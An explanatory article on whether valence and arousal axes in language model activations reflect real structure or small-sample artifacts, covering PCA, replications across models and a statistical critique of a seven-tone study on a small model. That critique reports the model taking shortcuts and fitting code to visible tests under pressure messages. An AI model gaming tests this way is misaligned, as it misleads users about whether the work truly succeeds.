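# Valence and arousal axes in language models: real structure or small-sample artifact?

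## How emotion axes are extracted from a language model

Psychologists place emotions on two scales: valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and arousal, which is how activated or calm it is. Several research groups have reported that emotions line up along similar scales in large language models' activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. The evidence comes from variations on one method, in which researchers average a model's activations over texts about each emotion, such as joy or fear, and then look for the directions in which these averages differ most. The direction of greatest difference often runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and the next, less consistently, from calm to excited ones. The best-known study compared 171 emotions in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, while others compared six or seven. How much such a result means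 depends on the details of the procedure.

### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token starts with a list of p numbers, and every layer computes an update and adds it to the list. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The value of p can range from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Google's Gemma 2 27B has p = 4,608 and 46 layers, so a 300-token story yields 13,800 lists, one per token per layer, or more than 63 million numbers.

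None of those numbers has a fixed meaning on its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one rotated the whole p-dimensional space, and rotated the model's weight matrices to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of all p coordinates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes the working assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction, known as the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, projecting an activation onto the direction (multiplying the two lists coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results) roughly measures how strongly the concept is present. A claim to have found a valence axis is a claim that valence corresponds to such a direction. The survey treats the hypothesis as unproven and cites representations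 that do not fit it.

### From texts to emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, set out the procedure that later studies copy or adapt. They listed 171 emotion words and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write one-paragraph stories in which a character experiences each emotion. For every emotion, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded the residual stream, mostly at a layer about two-thirds of the way up. Within each story they averaged over all tokens from the 50th onward, because the emotion should be apparent by then. They then averaged the 1,200 results for each emotion to get one list of p numbers.

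Most of what such an average contains reflects English prose, short fiction and the writer's habits rather than emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues removed this common part by subtracting the mean over all 171 emotions from each average, a method known as difference of means. Every emotion uses the same 100 topics, so whatever a topic adds to all emotions alike cancels in the subtraction. They then ran emotionally neutral texts through the model, found the directions that account for half the variation among those texts, and deleted these directions from the emotion vectors. Hollowell (2026) repeated the whole procedure on Gemma 2 27B in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, where the deletion removed 18% of the variance in the raw vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings hold without this step.

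A condition can be the tone of a message instead of an emotion word. In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, four coding tasks that have no correct solution, such as summing a list of any length in constant time without loops. After the model's first attempt, Usman sent a follow-up message in one of eight tones, including pressure, shame, curiosity and encouragement, with 20 conversations per tone. He took the activation at only the last token of the response, averaged it within each tone, and subtracted the average for the calm tone as a baseline. He then rescaled the seven remaining vectors to length one.

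Whether one subtracts a baseline or the overall mean sounds like a consequential choice. For the next stage of the analysis it usually makes no difference. That stage begins by subtracting the mean of the vectors, and if u is the raw average for one condition, ū the mean of the raw averages and b any baseline at all, then

(u − b) − (ū − b) = u − ū,

and the baseline drops out. It stays in the result only if something happens between the two subtractions, and in Usman's procedure something does. Rescaling stretches each vector by a different factor, so any peculiarity of the calm condition, including plain sampling error in its average, remains in all seven vectors in unequal amounts. The calm message was also no neutral one: it asked for "the most truthful, general, constraint-aware answer".

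### Principal component analysis

The researcher stacks the n vectors, one per condition, as the rows of a table with p columns, then subtracts each column's mean so that the n points are centred on the origin. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which the points vary most. In the notation of *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016), this direction is the unit-length vector of weights a that maximises the variance a′Sa, where S is the covariance matrix of the columns. The solution, called the first component or PC1, is the eigenvector of S with the largest eigenvalue λ, so it satisfies Sa = λa, and λ is the variance along it. Each later component (PC2, PC3 and so on) is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. A condition's score on a component is its projection onto that component, and a component's variance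 share is its λ divided by the sum of all the λs.

In an invented example with four emotions and p = 3, the column means of the raw averages are 10, 12 and 6.

| Condition | Raw average | After centring | PC1 score | PC2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| joyful | (17, 16, 11) | (7, 4, 5) | 9 | 3 |
| calm | (13, 18, 6) | (3, 6, 0) | 6 | −3 |
| sad | (5, 10, 2) | (−5, −2, −4) | −6 | −3 |
| afraid | (5, 4, 5) | (−5, −8, −1) | −9 | 3 |

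The variances of the three columns (the sum of the squared centred entries, divided by n − 1 = 3) are 36, 40 and 14, for a total of 90. PC1 is the direction with the largest variance, which is (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), with a variance of 78. The PC1 score for "joyful" is 7 × 2/3 + 4 × 2/3 + 5 × 1/3 = 9, and the other scores are calculated the same way. PC1 accounts for 78/90, or 87%, of the total variance. PC2 points along (1/3, −2/3, 2/3) and accounts for the remaining 12, or 13%.

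The signs in the table are arbitrary. If a solves the equation, so does −a, and with −a joy would score −9 and fear +9. The side on which a published plot puts the pleasant emotions is therefore arbitrary too. Before making any comparison, Hollowell fixed the sign of PC1 by requiring the anchor emotions "optimistic", "cheerful" and "happy" to score positive.

The limit that n places on the number of components matters more. Centred rows add up to zero, so the last one is always minus the sum of the others, and n vectors span at most n − 1 dimensions however large p is. (The toy vectors happen to lie in a plane, one dimension short of the limit.) With 171 emotions, there are at most 170 components, and the average share of the variance is 0.6%. With seven conditions, there are at most six, and the average share is 16.7%. Variance shares from studies of different sizes therefore can't be compared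 directly. Usman's PC1 accounts for 59.5% of the variance, which is under four times the average share for seven conditions. Hollowell's accounts for only 26.7%, but that is about 45 times the average for 171 emotions. Usman's PC2, at 16.8%, has almost exactly the average share. An above-average share for PC1 doesn't prove anything on its own, because PC1 is by definition the largest component and would exceed the average even in pure noise.

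PCA also doesn't use the row labels, so a researcher has to name the components. In the example, the order along PC1 (joyful, calm, sad, afraid) fits "pleasant to unpleasant", but it fits "safe to threatened" about as well. Jolliffe and Cadima describe the main uses of PCA as descriptive rather than inferential. It summarises the data in the table, and any claim about what produced the data needs further argument.

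### Valence, arousal and the circumplex

The names of the axes come from psychology. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) gives the standard definitions, in which valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, arousal from calm to excited, and a third scale, dominance, from submissive to dominant. In the circumplex model, which James Russell proposed in 1980, valence and arousal span a plane and the emotions lie around a circle in it. Starting from pleasure, the order is excitement, high arousal, distress, displeasure, depression, sleepiness and relaxation. *The Structure of Current Affect* (Barrett and Russell, 1999) argues that affect needs two dimensions, and that both appear in reports of feelings, in the meanings of emotion words across many cultures and in ratings of faces. *There is no happiness in positive affect* describes a rival version that rotates the axes by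 45 degrees, so that one runs from excited to sluggish and the other from distressed to relaxed. It treats the two versions as complementary descriptions of the same structure.

To match a component to one of these names, the larger studies use human norms, which are published averages of the ratings people give to words. For the emotions that appear in both the study and the norms, researchers compute the correlation r between component scores and ratings, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Sofroniew and colleagues and Hollowell could do this for 45 of their 171 emotions. Usman instead sorted five of his seven conditions into positive and negative by hand and compared PC1 with the difference between the two groups. He describes this labelling as after the fact and not confirmatory. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) has the model rate 27 emotion words for valence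 and arousal, then uses regression to find the combinations of components that best reproduce the ratings. These axes don't need to be named afterward because they were fitted to valence and arousal ratings.

### Texts and conditions are separate samples

Two easily confused numbers describe the size of such a study: m, the number of texts in each average, and n, the number of conditions.

A story about fear contains much besides fear, and averaging over many stories dilutes that other content. If the m texts being averaged are independent, the random error in each coordinate of the average shrinks with the square root of m. Averaging 1,200 stories reduces the error to about a thirty-fifth of what one story would give, while averaging 20 conversations reduces it only to between a quarter and a fifth. The error also accumulates over coordinates. If a single text has independent errors with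 variance σ² in each of p coordinates, the error in the averaged vector has a squared length of about pσ²/m. For σ = 1 and p = 4,608, the length is about 15 with 20 texts and 2 with 1,200. Real errors are correlated across coordinates, so these figures are only a guide, but an error that looks negligible in any one coordinate can be as large as the differences between emotions when all coordinates are combined.

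Increasing m does not remove peculiarities that all the texts of a condition share. Usman's 20 conversations per condition are four tasks run five times each, with the same follow-up message throughout the condition. The urgency message mentions a system that is down and an on-call team that is blocked. A thousand more runs would give a very precise average for that message but would still not separate urgency from server outages. The results can also depend on who wrote the texts. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used all 171 emotions but only nine stories for each, and ran two models on two sets of stories. For one of the models, Apertus-8B, the correlation between PC2 and human arousal ratings peaked at 0.17 on stories that Apertus had written and at 0.45 on stories by a Gemma model, although the emotions and m were the same.

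PCA describes the spread of the emotions on the list, so whether the same axes would order other emotions depends on how many are on the list and how they were chosen. Suppose the list in the toy example had been angry, disgusted, grieving and afraid. None of these is pleasant, so PC1 would have little variation in valence to pick up, even if all four vectors were measured perfectly. Repeating the analysis across models does not solve this problem if the emotions stay the same. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports a median correlation of 0.90 between PC1 and human valence ratings over 21 combinations of model and source material, but all 21 use the same six emotions, so the result is good evidence only about those six.

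This limit affects even the large studies, because they can check their axes only on emotions that have human ratings. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.72 between PC1 and human valence. When he resampled the 45 rated emotions with replacement 10,000 times, the 95% interval ran from 0.54 to 0.85. Each emotion's average is based on 1,200 stories, so the width of that interval comes almost entirely from the small number of emotions rather than from noise in the averages.

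The reported axes can be interpreted in three ways. First, valence and arousal may be the dimensions that organise a model's representations of emotion, and PCA recovers them. Second, the axes may be artifacts of small samples and free labelling. On this view, any handful of noisy vectors would yield similar directions, and researchers named them only after seeing the plot. Third, the axes may be real but be properties of language and the chosen texts, so that almost any numerical summary of the same stories would contain them, regardless of how the model processes those stories.

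## The case that the axes are real

Researchers who think the axes are real point out that different models, freshly written texts and different methods of analysis yield much the same arrangement of emotions, and that its leading directions match ratings people gave to emotion words in the 1970s. They argue that sampling noise would not produce such consistent results. Their claim has four parts: a model keeps emotions in a stable arrangement, valence is the direction in which emotions differ most, arousal comes next, and different models share all of this. The evidence is much better for some of these parts than for others.

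### The arrangement of 171 emotions in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues found that similar emotions have similar vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The cosine is high for fear and anxiety and for sadness and grief, but negative for joy and sadness. A clustering algorithm that divided the 171 vectors into ten groups put joy, excitement and elation in one group, sadness, grief and melancholy in another, and anger, hostility and frustration in a third. Neither result depends on PCA or on how anyone names the axes.

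In the PCA, PC1 accounts for 26% of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. PC2 accounts for 15% and separates serene and reflective states from angry and playful ones. (Some of the paper's figure labels give 27% and 14% instead.) On the 45 emotions that also appear in Russell and Mehrabian's 1977 norms, PC1 correlates with human valence ratings at r = 0.81 and PC2 with arousal ratings at r = 0.66. Squared, these correlations mean that PC1 accounts for about 66% of the variation in rated valence and PC2 for about 44% of the variation in rated arousal.

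The first two components together explain about 41% of the variance among the 171 vectors, so more than half of it lies outside the plane. In some layers, arousal corresponds to a mixture of PC2 and PC3, which the plot of the first two components doesn't show. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore describe valence and arousal in Claude as global factors, on top of which each family of emotions has its own content.

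Tables of all the pairwise cosines at 14 evenly spaced layers agree well from the early-middle layers to the late ones, so the arrangement does not depend on a lucky choice of layer for the main analysis. This is weaker evidence than 14 independent confirmations would be, because neighbouring layers share most of their content.

A better check used dialogues instead of stories. The researchers had a model write conversations between two speakers, each with a randomly assigned emotion, and extracted one set of vectors for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's. The two sets are nearly orthogonal, but the cosines among the 171 emotions follow much the same pattern in both sets and in the vectors from the stories. Because the dialogues were written separately, this pattern is unlikely to be an accident of how the stories were sampled.

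Individual vectors also seem to respond to more than emotional vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues took a message from someone who reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams. Activity along the "terrified" vector rose in the later layers, where the model has combined the number with its context. This supports the claim that the vectors represent emotions, but it does not show that valence and arousal are the right coordinates for them.

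The researchers call the geometry not "particularly surprising". They expect that a simple embeddings model (a program that turns a text into a list of numbers) might uncover similar structure in the same stories, or even in the emotion words alone. They treat the axes as a sanity check, because joy landing next to grief would have meant something was wrong with the extraction. Although this is the best-known evidence for the axes, the researchers used it to validate their vectors. They base their main claims on how Claude's behaviour changes when they add those vectors to its activations.

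### The same analysis on a different model

A pattern found in one company's model could partly reflect that model or choices the paper does not mention, so Hollowell changed the model and as little else as possible. He used the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant, and kept every setting the original paper discloses. Anthropic had not released its stories, so he had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones to the same design. He read 300 and judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion. None of the 300 used the emotion's name.

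| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B, base |
|---|---|---|
| Variance share of PC1 | 26% | 26.7% |
| Variance share of PC2 | 15% | 13.4% |
| PC1 and human valence (r) | 0.81 | 0.72 (95% interval 0.54 to 0.85) |
| PC2 and human arousal (r) | 0.66 | 0.67 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.80) |

Both of Claude's correlations fall inside Gemma's intervals, so with 45 words there is no sign of a real difference between the models. Hollowell also shuffled the ratings among the emotions 5,000 times, and no shuffle produced a correlation as high as the observed one on either axis. The cross-correlations are small, at −0.13 between PC1 and arousal and −0.02 between PC2 and valence. They rule out the possibility, which the main correlations leave open, that each component blends the two scales, as it would if the axes had rotated by 45 degrees.

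Hollowell's replication is closer to a confirmatory test than the other studies are, because copying an earlier analysis leaves little room to adjust it to fit the result. It is not fully confirmatory, though, because he set no numerical thresholds for failure, only named outcomes that would count as failures, such as a rotated blend. He also had to make choices that the original paper leaves open, including whether to run the PCA on all 171 emotions or only the 45 rated ones, and he switched to the full list during development. That choice matters for arousal, which stays on PC2 only with the full list and only in the later layers. He therefore counts valence as replicated and arousal as not replicated, despite the 0.67.

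The families of emotions also recur across models. The clustering algorithm starts from random positions and gives somewhat different groups each time, so Hollowell ran it 50 times and scored the agreement between groupings on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means the groupings are identical. Two runs on Gemma score 0.69 on average, and a run on Gemma scores 0.66 against the published groups for Claude. By this measure, the groups differ barely more between the two models than between runs on Gemma. The most stable families in Gemma (exuberant joy, hostile anger, and fear and overwhelm) also match Claude's best.

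All the vectors in both studies come from fiction written by Claude. Hollowell tested whether the geometry holds beyond that fiction, using web text, books, code and chat logs. For each of the 14,535 pairs of emotions, he measured how closely activity along the two vectors rises and falls together from token to token, and compared the result with the cosine between the vectors. The two measures correlate at r = 0.907. The correlation barely drops when he removes differences between documents (0.895) or discards the tokens with the most extreme activity (0.894). He used only 723 of the 47,274 documents, the ones that activated some vector most strongly, because he had stored token-by-token values only for those.

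Some of the 0.907 agreement follows from geometry alone. If activations varied equally in every direction, the correlation between activity along any two vectors would equal the cosine between them, whether or not the vectors represented emotions. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so the agreement is not automatic. Finding out how much of it comes from geometry would require a comparison with random vectors that have the same cosines. The result is good evidence that the arrangement persists in human-written text, but poor evidence that the arrangement is about emotion, and no evidence that valence and arousal are its main axes.

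Hollowell's replication establishes that the valence axis is not specific to Claude or to assistant training, and that it reappears with a new sample of stories. But both studies used the same word list, the same 45 ratings and the same story writer, so the replication cannot rule out that the axis depends on these.

### Other models, other texts

Several studies vary those factors, though each at a smaller scale. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, varied the model. He tested twelve models of between 1 and 8 billion parameters, a base and an instruction-tuned version from each of six families, on the same short passages describing 20 emotions and a neutral state. Because models of different widths have no common coordinates, he ranked the 210 pairwise cosines between the vectors within each model and correlated the rankings between models. A correlation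 of 1 means that the pairs are in the same order of similarity in both models.

Among the instruction-tuned models of the five families that Jeong calls mature, the correlations run from 0.74 to 0.92, with a mean of 0.83. In all five, the base model and its tuned version correlate even more strongly, at 0.92 or above, which fits Hollowell's finding that the structure is in place before assistant training. In the sixth family, Gemma-3 1B, the base model correlates with every other model at only about 0.2. But its activations point almost all the same way (unrelated neutral sentences have an average cosine of 0.997), and Jeong argues that this makes cosines too unreliable for the low correlation to count as a disagreement.

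These results are strong evidence that models share an arrangement of emotions, but they do not test whether valence and arousal are its main axes. Jeong did not compare the models with human ratings, and two models could agree on all 210 distances without having valence or arousal as a leading component. Every model also read the same passages, so any oddity shared by the passages for one emotion would push the models toward agreement. Jeong lists three explanations that his data cannot separate: predicting text leads every model to the same arrangement, the models learned from overlapping data, or the arrangement is a feature of human language.

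Jeong also found that the agreement depends on using the same procedure. Vectors from passages that a model reads and vectors from text that it generates gave arrangements that correlated at only 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B. When he changed only how the model's weights were stored, from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit integers, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.53. The lowest figures, 0.02 and 0.03, came from changing eight details of the generation procedure at once, including the layer, the token position and the baseline. These figures may exaggerate the problem for comparisons across studies, because the eight details also included the number of prompts and samples behind each vector. One version used five prompts with ten samples each, and the other used a single prompt with a single sample. Vectors from so few texts are mostly error, so their arrangement will not match another.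 Because Jeong changed the eight details together, he could not tell how much of the mismatch came from this error.

*Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025), which predates the Claude study by half a year, examined models from the Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral families. The researchers found the axes using neutral sentences that a model had rewritten in different emotional tones, so that mainly emotion varied. They then tested the models on eight collections of human writing, including Reddit comments, news headlines, Hindi short stories, German plays of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and French texts for children. For each emotion, they computed the cosine between its average vector in the human texts and its average vector in the rewritten sentences. The mean cosine ranged from 0.83 to 0.94 depending on the model, with little difference between English and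 the other languages.

That is evidence against the directions existing only in machine-written prose. It would be stronger if the main results also included the cosines between *different* emotions, since the averages of any two sets of texts tend to point in similar directions. Reichman and colleagues also report that the distances between emotions carry over to human text less well than the directions do, so they limit their claim to the directions. In the tuned version of OLMo 2, about half of the layers show severe distortion.

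Their axes agree with Claude's on valence and on little else. PC1 has happiness, surprise and excitement at one end and anger and fear at the other, and its ordering of the nine emotions stays much the same from layer to layer (a mean rank correlation of 0.87 in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B). They read PC2 as dominance, or how much control a person has, and PC3 as approach versus avoidance. They suggest arousal only as a possible reading of PC4. All four names are post hoc labels that aren't based on human norms. With only nine emotions, a component can often be named in more than one way. For example, PC2 has happiness and surprise opposite fear and sadness, so it could as easily have been called valence. Still, the fact that they placed arousal fourth, and only tentatively, carries some weight, because all three researchers knew the valence–arousal model and had every opportunity to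 find it.

In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) asked Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct to classify the emotion in Reddit comments that human annotators had labelled. They kept only the comments that the model classified correctly, 14% to 21% of them. For every pair of emotions, they trained a classifier on the model's activations and used its accuracy on new comments as the distance between the two, so emotions that were easier to tell apart were further apart. They then used multidimensional scaling, which draws a map from a table of distances, to place the emotions in a plane.

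Choi and Weber compared each map with human ratings of valence and arousal for 17 emotions from the ANEW norms. They rotated and uniformly scaled the map to fit the ratings, then measured how much of the variation in the ratings it reproduced. To estimate how well a map would fit by chance, they shuffled the labels 2,000 times and refitted the map each time. The real map fit the ratings better than the shuffled ones at the 5% level in 36 of 42 layers of Gemma, 17 of 32 layers of Mistral and 34 of 80 layers of LLaMA. Chance alone would produce about two, two and four such layers. Distances based on the cosines between average activations, which don't involve a classifier, led to the same conclusion.

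So the plane of valence and arousal is present in texts that no model wrote, on a set of ratings that the other studies did not use. The test does not show the order of the axes, because it lets the map rotate freely before measuring the fit. It also does not require a match on both scales, since a map that captures valence well and arousal badly can still fit better than the shuffled ones. Its maps are V-shaped, while the circumplex is round. Neutral states sit at the point of the V, and pleasant and unpleasant emotions run up the two arms. In this layout, arousal is partly a matter of how strongly pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and less of a separate scale.

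Choi and Weber explicitly do not claim that the space has few dimensions. Its variance is spread over many components, and the gap after the first eigenvalue is larger than in shuffled data in only 16 of Gemma's 42 layers. Their distance measure probably exaggerates this spread. The classifiers for Gemma are right more than 90% of the time on average, so nearly all pairs come out about equally far apart, and equidistant points have no leading direction. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that valence and arousal organise the emotions and the rest is detail.

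### What noise would not do

Agreement with human ratings is the easiest kind to assess, because we can calculate how much correlation to expect by chance. If an ordering of n emotions is unrelated to their ratings, the correlation between the two averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). For 45 emotions, that is 0.15. The correlations for valence in Claude and Gemma are 5.4 and 4.8 standard deviations from zero, and those for arousal are about 4.4. Picking the best of several components makes a chance match somewhat more likely, but not nearly enough to explain these values. With only six emotions, the standard deviation is 0.45, so a correlation of 0.8 is less than two standard deviations from zero.

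The replication addresses a different source of chance agreement, random error in the vectors. Hollowell used new stories and another model, so the errors in his vectors are unrelated to those in the originals, and there is no reason to expect them to produce the same axis. Jeong warns that small changes in procedure can wipe out the agreement between two analyses of a single model. This strengthens the case for valence, which comes first in studies that use different models, texts and methods of extracting the directions.

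There is very strong evidence that the valence axis is not noise. The evidence for the arousal axis comes mainly from two studies that used the same 171 words and the same story writer, and the person who ran one of them declines to call the arousal result replicated. Choi and Weber's joint test adds some support for arousal, while the fourth component reported by Reichman and colleagues adds almost none.

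This kind of argument rules out only errors that vary randomly between studies. Patterns shared by all emotional texts would recur as reliably as any structure the model computed, and Hollowell found part of the valence axis in Gemma's input embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent tokens before any layer has run. The geometry also doesn't show whether a model uses the axes. Testing that requires experiments that alter them.

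The argument also does not transfer to studies of six or seven conditions. The large studies are strong because they have many emotions, many texts for each and ratings collected independently. A small study that labels its first component afterwards has none of these. Finding that valence is the first component among 171 emotions makes it more plausible in advance that a similar-looking component in a small study is also valence, but does not prove it.

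## The case that small studies find axes that are not there

Sceptics can accept the results for Claude and Gemma and still distrust the studies with six to nine conditions. They argue that when there are so few points and the axis is named after the results are seen, an order that sounds like valence will often turn up whether or not the model has a valence axis. Usman's study of Qwen 3.5 0.8B is a good test of this argument because he published his code and data. He calls his map of the conditions exploratory and does not claim that the model has emotional states.

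### Usman's map of seven tones

Usman tested whether the tone of a follow-up message changes how a small model behaves when it cannot do what it was asked. He scored the replies in 160 conversations by searching for keywords. After the pressure message, 11 of 20 replies contained signs of a shortcut, such as "visible tests" or "special case", and 3 of 20 were clearly fitted to the tests the model could see. Open admissions, marked by words such as "impossible" and "cannot", were most common after the calm message (7 of 20) and the curiosity message (6 of 20).

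The seven difference vectors all peaked at the model's final layer, so Usman ran the PCA there. The vectors for approval and urgency are almost the same (cosine 0.957), while those for curiosity and urgency have a cosine of −0.252. PC1 has a cosine of 0.951 with the difference between his positive and negative groups, which contain five tones in all. This is the evidence for calling PC1 valence, but it is much weaker than it seems. Whether noise could produce PC1's 59.5% share of the variance is a separate problem.

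### What a cosine of 0.951 is worth

Someone free to sort seven conditions in any way has three choices for each: positive, negative or left out. That makes 3⁷ = 2,187 assignments. In 2 × 2⁷ − 1 = 255 of them at least one group is empty, and swapping the two groups only reverses the sign, so the number of different groupings is

(3⁷ − 2·2⁷ + 1)/2 = 966.

Suppose the PC1 scores are pure noise. Seven random draws from a standard normal distribution, sorted from largest to smallest, will on average be about 1.35, 0.76, 0.35, 0, −0.35, −0.76 and −1.35. A researcher who sees this order and then calls the top two conditions positive and the bottom two negative is comparing PC1 with a contrast that weights the seven conditions ½, ½, 0, 0, 0, −½ and −½.

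If the seven vectors are equally long and at right angles to one another, each can serve as its own coordinate axis. The cosine between PC1 and the contrast is then the cosine between the list of scores and the list of weights:

- The products of scores and weights add up to ½ × (1.35 + 0.76 + 0.76 + 1.35) = 2.11.
- The length of the list of scores is √(2 × (1.35² + 0.76² + 0.35²)) = 2.25.
- The length of the list of weights is √(4 × ¼) = 1.
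- The cosine is 2.11/2.25 = 0.94.

So noise, labelled after the fact, typically gives a cosine within about 0.01 of Usman's. That figure is for two tones against two. Usman labelled five, and the top two against the bottom three would typically give a slightly lower cosine, 0.91. Individual draws scatter around these typical values. Under the same assumptions, a grouping fixed in advance would reach 0.951 by luck about one time in a thousand. There are 966 possible groupings, so in a map of pure noise, on average about one of them reaches 0.951.

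The assumption of right angles actually favours Usman. His vectors are equally long, because he rescaled them, but they are far from orthogonal. If they were orthogonal, all six components would have the same share, 16.7%. When one component dominates, most of the difference between any two groups tends to lie along it, and almost any grouping will align with it fairly well. Let ρₖ be the correlation between the weights of a grouping and the scores on component k, and λₖ the variance of that component. The six squared correlations add up to 1, and

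cos² = λ₁ρ₁² / (λ₁ρ₁² + λ₂ρ₂² + … + λ₆ρ₆²).

For a grouping that has no special relation to any component, each ρ² is about 1/6. These factors cancel, leaving the variance share of PC1, so a meaningless grouping of Usman's tones would already have a cosine of about √0.595 = 0.77. To reach 0.951, a grouping needs a correlation of roughly 0.75 with the PC1 scores, if the remaining variance is spread evenly over the other five components (it isn't quite, since PC2 has 16.8%). With seven conditions, a correlation that high occurs by chance about one time in twenty, so around 50 of the 966 groupings would reach 0.951.

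The figure of 966 overstates the number of plausible groupings, though, because the labels' meanings rule most of them out. Encouragement and curiosity are pleasant on any ordinary reading, and pressure, shame and threat are unpleasant. Approval and urgency could each go in either group or be left out, which gives nine groupings. If each grouping has a one in a thousand chance of reaching 0.951, the chance that at least one does is below 1%. If each has a one in twenty chance, it is below 45%, and probably far below, because the nine groupings share five conditions and so tend to reach or miss 0.951 together. The main weakness of the 0.951 is therefore the dominance of PC1, which makes high cosines easy to get, and the number of possible groupings is secondary.

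Usman also had a reason to try valence first. He cites the Claude study, where PC1 had turned out to be valence, so he was not choosing freely among all possible labels. But he had not decided beforehand which conditions to group as positive and which as negative, and that choice affects the fit. Approval sounds pleasant, yet its vector nearly coincides with the one for urgency, so a researcher who counts approval as positive and urgency as negative gets a worse fit than one who leaves either of them out. There may be good reasons to leave approval out (wanting someone's approval feels different from having it), but reasons found after seeing the map are weak support for doing so.

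Qwen may still have a valence axis. One would expect the 0.951 if PC1 were valence, but it would also not be very surprising if PC1 were something else that happened to separate the same tones.

### The shared baseline

The cosines between the tones have a problem of their own, which comes from measuring all seven vectors from the same calm average. Let eᵢ stand for everything peculiar to tone i, including sampling error and quirks of its message, and e₀ for everything peculiar to calm. Suppose that these peculiarities are unrelated, which in thousands or even hundreds of dimensions makes them nearly orthogonal, and that each has squared length s. For two different tones,

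(eᵢ − e₀) · (eⱼ − e₀) ≈ e₀ · e₀ = s,

while each difference has squared length 2s. Their cosine is therefore s/2s = 0.5. Two tones with nothing in common look fairly similar because both have had the same thing subtracted from them.

In a table like Usman's, the neutral value is thus closer to 0.5 than to 0. The 0.957 between approval and urgency is still well above neutral, but by only about half as much as it seems. The −0.252 between curiosity and urgency becomes more striking. If Usman had subtracted the mean of all eight tones, the neutral value would have been −1/7, or about −0.14, and unrelated tones would have looked slightly opposed. If he had instead averaged k calm messages, each as peculiar as the original, the neutral value would have been 1/(k + 1), or about 0.09 for ten messages.

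The baseline distorts PC1 less than it distorts the cosines, because it affects PC1 only through the rescaling to length one. But rescaling stretches the shortest vectors most, so PC1 could partly rank the tones by how far they are from calm. That ranking would be easy to mistake for valence if the pleasant tones are the closest to calm. Curiosity may be one such tone, since it produced nearly as many open admissions as calm did. Comparing the lengths of the seven vectors before rescaling would show how large the effect on PC1 is. If the lengths are similar, the effect is small.

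### One message per tone

The more serious fault is that Usman wrote only one message for each tone, and the messages differ in what they tell the model to do as well as in mood. He permits shortcuts in the pressure message and discusses impossibility in the curiosity message. A model that follows instructions would take more shortcuts after the first and talk more about impossibility after the second, even if it represented no emotions. Usman's scoring would register both changes because he searched for words including "shortcut" and "impossible".

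The same confound affects the activations. Usman recorded them at the last token of the reply, after the model had written a short rationale and a block of code, so they can reflect the kind of answer it gave. An axis from "explained that the task is impossible" to "wrote a narrow workaround" would put curiosity at one end and pressure at the other, just as a valence axis would. With one message per tone, PCA cannot separate the two.

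Psychologists ran into this problem decades ago. An experimenter who wants to know whether people read nouns faster than verbs can test only some nouns and verbs. If the analysis treats those words as the only ones that matter, any oddity of the sample can be mistaken for a fact about nouns and verbs in general. Herbert Clark named this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy in 1973. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, by Forster and Dickinson, reports simulations in which the tests then in use gave false positives, in extreme cases, at least ten times as often as intended.

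How little extra runs help can be calculated. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, separates the variation that comes from the wording of a prompt from the variation between runs. If a tone has w wordings with r runs of each, the error variance of its average is

σ²(wording)/w + σ²(run)/(wr).

If both variances are 1, Usman's design, with one wording and 20 runs, has an error variance of 1 + 0.05 = 1.05. Increasing the runs to a thousand would reduce it only to 1.001. Using twenty wordings with one run each, also 20 conversations, would reduce it to 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10.

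*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticises studies that treat a single output as typical of a prompt, and so mistake random variation between runs for an effect of the prompt. Usman avoids this mistake by running 20 conversations per tone. He can therefore say with some confidence that these eight messages affect the model differently, though he cannot attribute the differences to the eight tones.

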